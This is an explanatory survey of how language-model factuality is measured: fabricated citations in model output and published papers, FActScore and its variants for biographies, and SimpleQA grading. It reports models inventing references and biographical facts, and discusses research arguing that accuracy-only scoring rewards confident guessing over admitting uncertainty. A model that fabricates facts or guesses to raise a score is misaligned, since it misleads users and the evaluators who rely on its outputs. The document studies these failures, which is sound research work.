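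A checker is more useful if it reports what is wrong with a reference, not just whether it passes. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a cited work exists and whether the reference's details match it. A sample report in The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* flags two of 34 references, one for a mismatched preprint number and one for a discrepancy in the title. Either could be a copying mistake in a reference to a real paper, which an author could quickly check.

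### How often models invent references

Early studies found very high error rates in the references that language models produced. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. According to Naser, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that Agrawal and colleagues found error rates that fell from over 70% to under 50% as the models improved.

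The most informative recent measurement comes from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it with its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. The models had no web search, and the newest dated from May 2026. The researchers searched four indexes for each title and reviewed every possible match by hand. They sorted the 24,518 replies into four groups:

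- **Fabricated (55.4%):** the title matches no paper they could find.
- **Verifiable (30.9%):** the title is real and at least one identifier leads to the same paper.
- **Partial match (12.0%):** the title is real but no identifier leads to the paper.
- **Declined (1.7%):** the model refused to supply a reference.

One partial match had the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease, but its PubMed number belonged to a paper on orthodontics.

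Topaz and colleagues found that 97% of the verifiable references gave the right journal and 96% gave the right year, but only 52% gave the right author list. Models typically gave the correct first author and invented the rest. A reference to a real paper may therefore name people who had nothing to do with it and omit some who did the work.

| Model | Verifiable, share of all replies | Authors correct, share of verifiable references | Everything correct, share of all replies |
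|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 68% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 29% | 20% |

The three models are almost equally good at finding a real paper, so a study that checked only this would miss the difference in how accurately they list authors. Some of that difference may be due to style, because the rule requires every listed name to be correct and in the right order but accepts a list shortened with "et al.". A model passes if it gives one correct name followed by "et al.", but can fail if it lists all eight authors and gets only the last one wrong.

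Refusals also affect the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all replies, but it declined 52.1% of the time. When it did give a reference, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. That is worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined and fabricated references in 13.0% of all replies.

In most of the passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated. Models could have learned these fake references from the published literature, but they rarely repeated them and usually invented new ones. Topaz and colleagues adjusted for the mix of passages, which made little difference to the results.

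Naser instead asked ten models for references on topics in four areas, including structural engineering and biomedicine. The models gave 69,557 references, and the share labelled hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model did worse when asked for recent rather than foundational work. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, the program found no references in any of the 3,030 replies. Naser also found that agreement between models is a useful filter, because 95.6% of the works that at least three models cited were real.

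Web search should make it easier for a model to find papers that exist, but *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* warns that a model connected to a database may still invent or corrupt bibliographic data while processing the search results. Topaz and colleagues suggest having the search tool supply the whole record, so that the model doesn't fill in the authors itself.

A real paper may still fail the fifth check, which is whether its text supports the claim. On ALCE, a 2023 benchmark that scores answers with citations, even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers, though current systems may do better. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether papers supported the claims they were cited for, so a reference they count as correct in every detail may be irrelevant to the passage.

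### Invented references in published papers

Invented references are much less common in the literature than in tests of models, because authors can catch them before they submit a paper. The rate in the literature is also harder to measure, since some references matched no record even before chatbots.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, dealt with this by measuring the increase. They checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint collections and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A search in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of the titles. Removing non-academic sources and correcting badly extracted titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a search in Google Scholar resolved some of the rest. The researchers then compared the remaining share with its level before language models came into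 wide use:

Invented references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references

For example, if the unmatched share rose from 1.0% to 1.4% in a set of a million references, the estimate would be 4,000 invented references among 14,000 unmatched ones. The method can't identify which 4,000 were invented. It also assumes that ordinary errors and database gaps haven't become more common. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, which supports this assumption.

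By August 2025, an estimated 1.91% of references in SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law, were invented, compared with 0.39% in arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% in bioRxiv, which covers biology. Zhao and colleagues project a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued. They consider this a lower bound because they count only titles that don't exist. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and they suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed to it.

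Peer review removed few of the invented references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals. The published versions still contained 85.3% of those references.

Other studies looked for individual papers with invented references. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences and found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 (2.6% of that year's papers). They checked only references that mentioned those conferences or arXiv, so they probably missed some. *HALLMARK* cites an audit by the company GPTZero that found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. One of the worst cases, found in an earlier audit by Topaz and colleagues, was a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

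An invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's authors used a language model. Sakai and colleagues point out that the authors may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager that already contained the error.

Some invented references also credit real people with work they didn't write. One example from Sakai and colleagues credits Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black with a 2022 article about AI for language learning. The article doesn't exist, but the link opens a real paper by other people about a language model called Canine, so anyone who checked only that the link worked would have accepted the reference.

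Zhao and colleagues studied this on a larger scale in the arXiv references. To reduce confusion between people with the same name, they matched an author to a scholar's profile only if the citing paper was close in subject to that scholar's own work. Authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match any profile than those named in real ones, so some of the names are probably invented too. Those who matched had 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. Checking only that an author exists would therefore accept many of the names in invented references, often those of prominent scholars.

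### Why the rates differ

Studies use different rules to decide which errors make a reference fake. The table applies four of these rules to the same three references, assuming that any real title is reproduced exactly.

| Reference | Topaz and colleagues | Naser | Sakai and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real title, right year and working DOI, but all authors wrong | Verifiable, with an author error | Confirmed (80 points) | Not flagged | Matched |
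| Real title, but wrong authors, wrong year and no working DOI | Partial match | Hallucinated (60 points) | Not flagged | Matched |
| Title of no existing paper | Fabricated | Hallucinated | Flagged, then checked by hand | Unmatched |

Only Topaz and colleagues would count the false authors in the first row as an error. Their results suggest that such errors are common, so the rate of invented papers in the other three studies could be low even if many real papers were credited to the wrong people.

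How uncertain cases are counted can change a rate just as much. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports an automatic check of 40,840 citations that labelled 21.7% real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable. The fabrication rate is 43% of all citations, 66% if the unverifiable ones are left out, and 78% if they are counted as fabricated. Even the 43% may be too high, because Semantic Scholar was unavailable during the check, which will have missed some real papers as a result. A later stage of the study is meant to correct for this.

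Rates per reference can't be compared with rates per paper either. If 0.4% of references are invented and each paper has 42 references, about 17% of papers are affected if each affected paper has one invented reference, but only 1.7% if each has ten.

The share of references that can be verified also depends on the request. Naser confirmed 71% of the references from DeepSeek V3.1, while Topaz and colleagues could verify only 45% of the same model's replies. Their rule is stricter because it requires a working identifier, but their task is also harder. A model asked to fill a gap in a particular passage has to find a paper that fits, whereas one asked for influential work on a topic can choose papers cited often in its training data.

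## Scoring a written biography fact by fact

A reference is a single claim, but even a short biography contains dozens, usually some true and some false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method that splits such a text into small facts and computes the share that Wikipedia supports. The score measures factual precision.

### How FActScore works

1. **Choose people.** Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, spread evenly over five levels of prominence and four parts of the world.
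2. **Request a biography.** The prompt is "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name.
3. **Split it.** A language model breaks each sentence into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
4. **Retrieve passages.** For each fact, a program finds the five most relevant passages in the person's Wikipedia article.
5. **Label each fact.** A second model, the judge, reads the passages and decides whether the fact is true. In the original study, human annotators also labelled every fact, which cost about $4 per biography.
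6. **Average.** The program computes the share of supported facts in each biography and averages over people.

As a formula, for a biography y,

f(y) = supported facts in y ÷ all facts in y

FActScore = average of f(y) over the biographies the model wrote

Suppose the made-up physicist Tomasine Veldrup had a Wikipedia article, and a model wrote: "Tomasine Veldrup is a Danish physicist born in 1974. She studied in Aarhus and moved to Oslo in 2006." The article confirms her nationality, profession and year of birth, but it places her studies in Copenhagen and doesn't mention Oslo.

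| Atomic fact | Wikipedia article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Veldrup is Danish | Agrees | Supported |
| Veldrup is a physicist | Agrees | Supported |
| Veldrup was born in 1974 | Agrees | Supported |
| Veldrup studied in Aarhus | Names Copenhagen | Not supported |
| Veldrup moved to Oslo in 2006 | No mention | Not supported |

The biography scores 3/5, or 60%. A fact that the article contradicts costs as much as one that it merely omits.

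If the model declines to write a biography, that person is left out of the average. But the code released by Min (2023) does not detect abstentions by default. Its optional generic detector recognises only replies that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain "provide more". A reply such as "I don't know who that is" would go to the splitter, and would be excluded from the average only if the splitter found no facts in it.

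The code also includes a length penalty, which the formula in the paper lacks. If a biography has n facts and n is 10 or less, the program multiplies its score by

Penalty = exp(1 − 10/n)

Veldrup's biography contains five facts, so its score is multiplied by exp(−1), or 0.37, and falls from 60% to 22%. The penalty applies below ten facts, or about two sentences, so it rarely affects models that write full paragraphs. Users can turn it off, and the program reports the score with and without it.

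### What the original study found

According to the human annotators, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, 71.5%. These systems date from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of their sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The annotators also had a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that they thought should be removed from the biography without a check. Some were about another subject, and others depended on an earlier false claim. For example, ChatGPT's output might wrongly put an actor in a television series and then add that the series is a television series. The published scores nevertheless treat irrelevant facts as failures. Including abstentions, ChatGPT's results were 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant,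 and

50.0 ÷ (50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3) = 58.3%

Without the irrelevant facts, ChatGPT would have scored about 65% and PerplexityAI about 85%. The change is larger for PerplexityAI because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

Scores depended heavily on how well known the person was, which Min and colleagues measured by page views or mentions in Wikipedia, whichever was higher. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent group (at least 100,000) to 16% for the most obscure (fewer than 100). PerplexityAI searches the web, but its score still fell by half. ChatGPT's overall score of 58% depends on the sample's even mix of prominent and obscure people. A random sample of Wikipedia's subjects would probably contain a larger share of obscure people and give a lower score.

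Precision also fell towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that models tend to begin with widely repeated information, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones.

Automating the labels made it possible to test many more models. Min and colleagues report that their estimator comes within 2% of the human score, but no single judge was that close for all three systems. The table compares the two judges they recommend. One uses ChatGPT, and the other uses a version of Meta's LLaMA with a second test, which hides each word of the fact and measures how well that word can be predicted from Wikipedia passages.

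| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA with the second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

The LLaMA judge's score is very close to the human score for the first two systems but ten points too low for PerplexityAI. Someone evaluating a new model has no human score to compare with, so they can't know which judge to trust.

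A judge's average score can be close to correct even when many of its labels are wrong. If it accepts five false facts and rejects five true ones, the errors cancel out. ChatGPT was better than LLaMA at judging individual facts, but its scores were too high because most of its mistakes were accepting false facts.

The two judges later scored biographies of 500 other people, and Min and colleagues list the results on the package's official page. The ChatGPT judge gave GPT-4 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6%, while the LLaMA judge gave them 59.9% and 60.4%. The LLaMA judge's scores are 11 to 13 points lower, and they reverse the order of the two models. The two judges produce broadly similar rankings across 12 models, whose scores range from about 16% to 73%, so either judge can separate models that are far apart.

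### True facts about two people

FActScore checks each fact separately, so it can give a perfect score to a biography that mixes facts about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. One of Meta's Llama models wrote a paragraph about a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. No such person existed, but the paragraph scores 100% because Wikipedia supports both dates.

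To find out how common this is, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave models the five passages that best matched each name and asked for a biography. They then scored the results with D-FActScore, a version of the measure that works as follows:

1. Group the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
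3. Check all the facts in the group against that page alone.

If the merged biography had six facts from the swimmer's page and four from the other man's, and the program chose the swimmer, the score would fall from 100% to 60%. A paragraph that clearly described two different Dick Hanleys would still score 100%, because its facts would form two groups.

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

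| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama drops below Tulu on D-FActScore. Llama copied sentences from the passages more faithfully, which helped its FActScore, but it was worse at telling the people apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore produced the same ranking but scored Llama too high, at 86.4%.

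The original FActScore program is less vulnerable than this comparison suggests, because it searches only the article on the person in the prompt and would reject most facts about a namesake. But that works only if the evaluator has decided which namesake the model should describe. A user who types "Dick Hanley" could mean either man, and a correct biography of the one the evaluator didn't choose would fail. D-FActScore selects the page that fits the biography, so it accepts a correct biography of either man. It has the opposite weakness from the existence check for scholars, which accepts a name without checking whose it is.

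Grouping doesn't solve the problem of false connections between true facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that attributes Tokyo's population to the height of Mount Fuji.

### Trivial and repeated facts

Every atomic fact has the same weight, so a biography scores higher if it contains more safe statements. Suppose the splitter adds "Veldrup is a scientist" and "Veldrup works in physics" to her five facts, although the text of the biography hasn't changed. The score rises from 3/5 (60%) to 5/7 (71%). With the length penalty, it rises from 22% to 47%, because the program also treats the biography as longer.

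*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows a real splitter turning a single description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Repetition can also lower a score if the repeated fact is false, but the facts a model repeats most are probably its safest ones.

A model can also pad a biography with facts about something else. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examines five training methods meant to make models more accurate, one of which rewards a model for each claim that evidence supports. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained this way replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The reply contained nothing about Suarez, yet the part of the reward meant to measure factual accuracy was 0.93, close to its maximum.

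When Amatya and colleagues used a program to remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by four to seven points for the models that wrote full biographies. This drop may overstate the problem, since human annotators confirmed only 55% of the program's removals.

Repetition is easier to fix than irrelevance. *TriQua* (2026) removes duplicate facts after splitting the text, so repetition affects its score less. Filtering out irrelevant facts requires deciding what belongs in a biography, which may include a sentence explaining the person's employer or home town.

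### What a biography leaves out

Precision does not measure omissions. A biography that contains only "Veldrup is a physicist" would score 100% without the length penalty. Min and colleagues give a subtler example about Mary I of England. The text explains that the annulment of her father's marriage removed her from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen, so it would be incomplete even if every sentence were correct.

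In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks facts with web searches, and a score called F1@K that combines precision with a form of recall. If a text makes T claims, of which S are supported, then

Precision: P = S/T

Recall: R = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. With K = 20, a longer biography can now beat a more precise one:

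| Biography | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 3 | 60% | 15% | 24% |
| Long | 40 | 20 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The two scores can also rank real models differently. *HalluLens* (2025) reports results on LongFact, a set of questions on many subjects. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision (92.8%) but an F1@64 of only 73.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64 (95.0%). With K = 178, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score was 66.4%.

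The choice of K is a weakness of the method. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower. In Amatya and colleagues' study, one group of models included five that answered in a word or two, which lowered K to 5. The same biographies by Llama 3.1 8B scored 44% with K = 5 and 33% with K = 29. That difference is larger than most differences between the models that wrote full biographies.

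F1@K also doesn't measure which facts are missing. A biography of Mary I could reach K with details of her childhood and never mention that she became queen. Measuring real recall requires a list of facts that a good biography should contain. *PolitNuggets* (2026), a test about lesser-known political facts, has such a list and checks both how well the biography covers each fact on it and whether the list supports each fact in the biography.

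*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also starts from collected facts. It uses biographies that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 524 computer scientists and estimates how often a biography is consistent with a known fact about its subject. This method avoids splitting the biography but may miss an invented detail that conflicts with none of the collected facts.

### Sentences that nobody can check

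Biographies often contain praise, which is neither true nor false, so a checker cannot verify it. One biography by PerplexityAI compared an actor's achievements to the heroism of the characters he had played. Min and colleagues found that five of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI facts they examined were subjective. These five counted as errors in the score, although some came straight from quotations in Wikipedia.

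Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to avoid this. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state and include the details needed to identify it. It also uses the surrounding sentences, so that "His notable film credits include The Game" becomes a claim about a named actor. In 93% of comparisons, annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, adds that a reliable external source should be able to confirm the claim.

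The available evidence may not settle a claim, even one that is verifiable in principle. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims, each against up to ten search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so its unsupported rate mostly measures missing evidence rather than false statements.

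### Errors and gaps in Wikipedia

The choice of reference record has a similar effect. Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself. For example, its text and one of its tables give different starting years for Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See. More often, it omits a true fact. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and checked them against the wider web. Three were true, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere.

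These gaps can't explain the low scores for obscure people. If 10% of the unsupported facts about the rarest group were true, ChatGPT's score there would rise from 16% to about 24%. The check covered only 30 facts, so the share that is true could be as high as 27%. Even then, the score would rise only to about 39%, less than half of the 80% for the most prominent group.

Amatya and colleagues found a larger gap when they checked biographies by Llama 3.1 8B against both records. Precision was 35% with web search and 14% with Wikipedia. Their averages imply that the web supported about three in ten of the claims that Wikipedia did not. Some of the gap is probably because the program failed to find the right passage, since it searched Wikipedia articles in pieces of only 25 words. Changing the record also changed how the training methods ranked.

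VeriScore checks claims against only the titles, links and short extracts in web search results, which may omit the relevant sentence. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes another tool, FaStFact, that retrieves longer parts of documents for this reason. The web also contains more pages about other people with the same name, so a judge has to notice when a page describes someone else.

### Testing the splitter and the judge

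OpenAI has retired the model that FActScore originally used to split text into facts, so nobody can reproduce the 2023 pipeline exactly. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version of the splitting and judging. A replacement splitter still changes the score if it divides sentences differently. If it split "Veldrup moved to Oslo in 2006" into a move and a date, her biography would have six facts and score 50% instead of 60%. Min and colleagues' annotators split 18% of the original splitter's facts further and merged 34%.

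Even the same splitter can give different results. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same texts, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and both judged that 24 weren't actually claims. Where they agreed on a verdict, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates applied to all the Llama biographies, the model's precision on the web would be about 57%, not 35%. This correction is rough because the sample was balanced between labels and included other kinds of text, but it suggests that the published score is much too low.

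The problems are greater in languages other than English. Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested each part of the pipeline in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* and found that none of the models they used gave consistently reliable scores across languages.

Evaluators can also overstate the precision of their results by treating facts about the same person as independent. A model that confuses two namesakes may get ten facts wrong at once. *It's All Training* (2026), which scores answers about 500 subjects of Wikipedia articles, therefore computes its margins of error by resampling the subjects instead of individual facts. Suppose a test has 500 biographies with 15 facts each, and half of all facts are supported. Treating the 7,500 facts as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. If scores for individual people have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correct standard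 error is 1.1 points.

### Biography scores for recent models

AI companies have continued to use the FActScore prompts, but often with different records and judges. The same name can therefore refer to quite different measurements:

| Evaluation | Reference record | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Wikipedia | People, ChatGPT or LLaMA | Share supported |
| OpenAI | The web | OpenAI's o3 | Share of errors |
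| *It's All Training* | Wikipedia | DeepSeek-V3 | Share supported |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the most detailed of the company evaluations. The model o3 lists the claims relevant to the prompt, which should remove most padding, then checks them on the web in batches of ten and labels each one true, false or unsure. In the card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, GPT-5's reasoning version made errors in 3.7% of its claims without web access, the lowest rate of the seven models shown, compared with 24.2% for o3. The highest rate was 37.7%. o3 also judged its own biographies, and given its 24.2% error rate, it doesn't seem to have scored them especially leniently.

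The differences were much smaller with web access. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the error rate was 1.0% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 5.7% for o3. The other three models matched GPT-5 or fell between the two.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, also turned the score around when it announced Grok 4.1 in November 2025, so that lower is better. VentureBeat reported a fall from 9.89% in earlier versions to 2.97%. Someone who didn't know about the reversal could mistake 2.97% for a disastrous result.

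Subtracting GPT-5's 3.7% error rate from 100% doesn't give a score directly comparable with ChatGPT's 58% in 2023. Checking facts against the web instead of Wikipedia changed Llama's precision by 21 points in Amatya and colleagues' test, so the change of source could account for part of the improvement, though hardly all of it. An error rate also doesn't show whether a model wrote fewer facts or declined to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts beside the score.

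The measure still separates strong models from weak ones when they answer from memory, but it is close to its limit for the best models with web search. If 500 biographies contain 30 claims each, an error rate of 1% means 150 errors among 15,000 claims. A judge that wrongly rejected 1% of true claims would report about 150 errors even if every claim were true. To rank models at this level, evaluators would have to check the rejected claims by hand or choose people whose biographies are harder to get right.

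The standard test includes only people with a Wikipedia page, so it leaves out many people who are harder for models to describe accurately. A private citizen such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen could not have appeared in it. Martin Monperrus, a researcher who is not widely known, asked several models for his biography and marked the errors himself. A person's own memory is a more complete reference than most records, but it can be used to check only one biography.

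## Scoring short questions about people, and answers of "I don't know"

A question with one correct answer avoids many of the problems of scoring a biography. If evaluators ask what year a physicist was born, they don't have to split the reply into facts or decide which ones matter. They can also count how often the model declines to answer, whereas FActScore leaves people out of its average if the model won't write about them.

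### The tests

PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test made up of questions and publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details about it. So outsiders can't tell how many people it covers or how well known they are.

SimpleQA, also from OpenAI, is public. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, which include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira). About 24% of the answers are people and 33% are dates. The share of questions about people is unknown, because some of the dates, such as the day an album went gold, have little to do with anyone's life.

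One human annotator wrote each question and a second answered it independently. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers agreed. They then had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, and from the results they estimated that about 3% of the test is faulty. A model that knew everything would therefore score about 97%. One faulty question concerns Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, for which two reputable websites give different dates.

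The annotators could also keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore higher than they would be for ordinary questions about people.

Two later tests work in much the same way. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removes near-duplicates from the original set, rebalances the topics and resolves conflicts between sources, leaving 1,000 questions. FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts from questions that reflect many users' interests and keeps the hard ones. Like FActScore, it uses Wikipedia as the reference record, and Wikipedia has to support every answer.

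### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

SimpleQA has three grades. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges. Otherwise it counts as not attempted. For example, if the question asks for the birth year of the made-up physicist Tomasine Veldrup and the reference answer is 1974, then "1974" is correct, "I think it was 1972, but I'm not sure" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted.

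| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "1974" | Correct |
| "1975" | Incorrect |
| "1974, or possibly 1975" | Incorrect |
| "In the 1970s" | Not attempted |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted |

The rule treats hedging more harshly than vagueness. The third reply would help a user more than the fourth, yet only the third counts as an error. A language model assigns the grades, and when Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with only two of the grades.

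It is also hard to tell from a grade of "not attempted" whether declining was reasonable. When Monperrus asked models for his biography, Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. He accepts this as true, since he isn't a public figure, but calls the lack of any biographical information a different kind of failure.

### Three rates from the same counts

If a model gives C correct and I incorrect answers and leaves N questions unattempted, its accuracy is C ÷ (C + I + N), which is the same as recall. An evaluator can report errors as a share of all questions, I ÷ (C + I + N), or of attempted questions only, I ÷ (C + I). The second figure equals 100% minus precision.

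Wei and colleagues' results for two models from 2024, scaled to 1,000 questions, show how much the choice matters:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 382 | 57 |
| Incorrect | 608 | 193 |
| Not attempted | 10 | 750 |
| Accuracy | **38%** | 6% |
| Error rate over all questions | 61% | **19%** |
| Error rate over attempted questions | **61%** | 77% |

Claude made far fewer errors in total than GPT-4o because it attempted only a quarter of the questions. When it did answer, a larger share of its answers were wrong. Reporting only the "hallucination rates" of 19% for Claude and 61% for GPT-4o would be accurate but would hide this.

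Wei and colleagues combine precision and accuracy into an F-score, in the same way as F1@K combines precision and recall. With these counts, it simplifies to

F = 2C ÷ (C + I + N + C + I)

One more attempt adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, if the answer is right, 2 to its numerator. So a guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 30% gains on average from any guess that is more than 15% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards some guessing, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

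### Why accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each invented a different title and gave the wrong year.

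Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that such guesses persist partly because the usual scoring rewards them. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right about Veldrup's year of birth. Under plain accuracy, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. If an error costs three points instead, the expected scores are:

| Rule | Answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
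| Plain accuracy | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Three points off for an error | 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 | 0 |

The model should therefore guess under the first rule and abstain under the second. In general, if an error costs L points and the chance of being right is q, answering is worthwhile when

q − (1 − q) × L > 0, or q > L ÷ (1 + L)

A penalty of one point for a wrong answer puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, three points at 75% and nine points at 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

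This matters if developers choose between versions of a model by their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. They first asked the questions as usual, then added a line telling the models to make their best guess.

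| Model | Instruction | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It scored lower on the usual test because it declined to answer more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

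They also tried to reduce errors by having a model answer each question twice and give the first answer only if it judged the two consistent. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the error rate from about 28% to 9% but lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. Three other models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change, but if each error deducts a point, Gemini's score rises from 0.43 to 0.52.

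Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess or abstain depending on the penalty, as students do in an exam with negative marking. With the penalty stated, the consistency method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. When there was no penalty, the method used the second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining.

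### Facts that appear once in the training text

Scoring explains why models might keep guessing, but not why they produce false birthdays in the first place. Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and Santosh Vempala first made the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the later papers extend it to questions and to replies of "I don't know".

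Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't give that person's birthday. So if someone asks for another birthday, drawn in the same way as the first 1,000, there is also about a 20% chance that the training text doesn't include it. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

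The model can only guess birthdays that are missing from the text, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The expected errors therefore come from these guesses. A model could in principle memorise all 200 birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help.
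- The training text contains no false statements, though it may contain "I don't know".
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Questions come up as often in use as in the training text.
- The model is roughly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur in the text.

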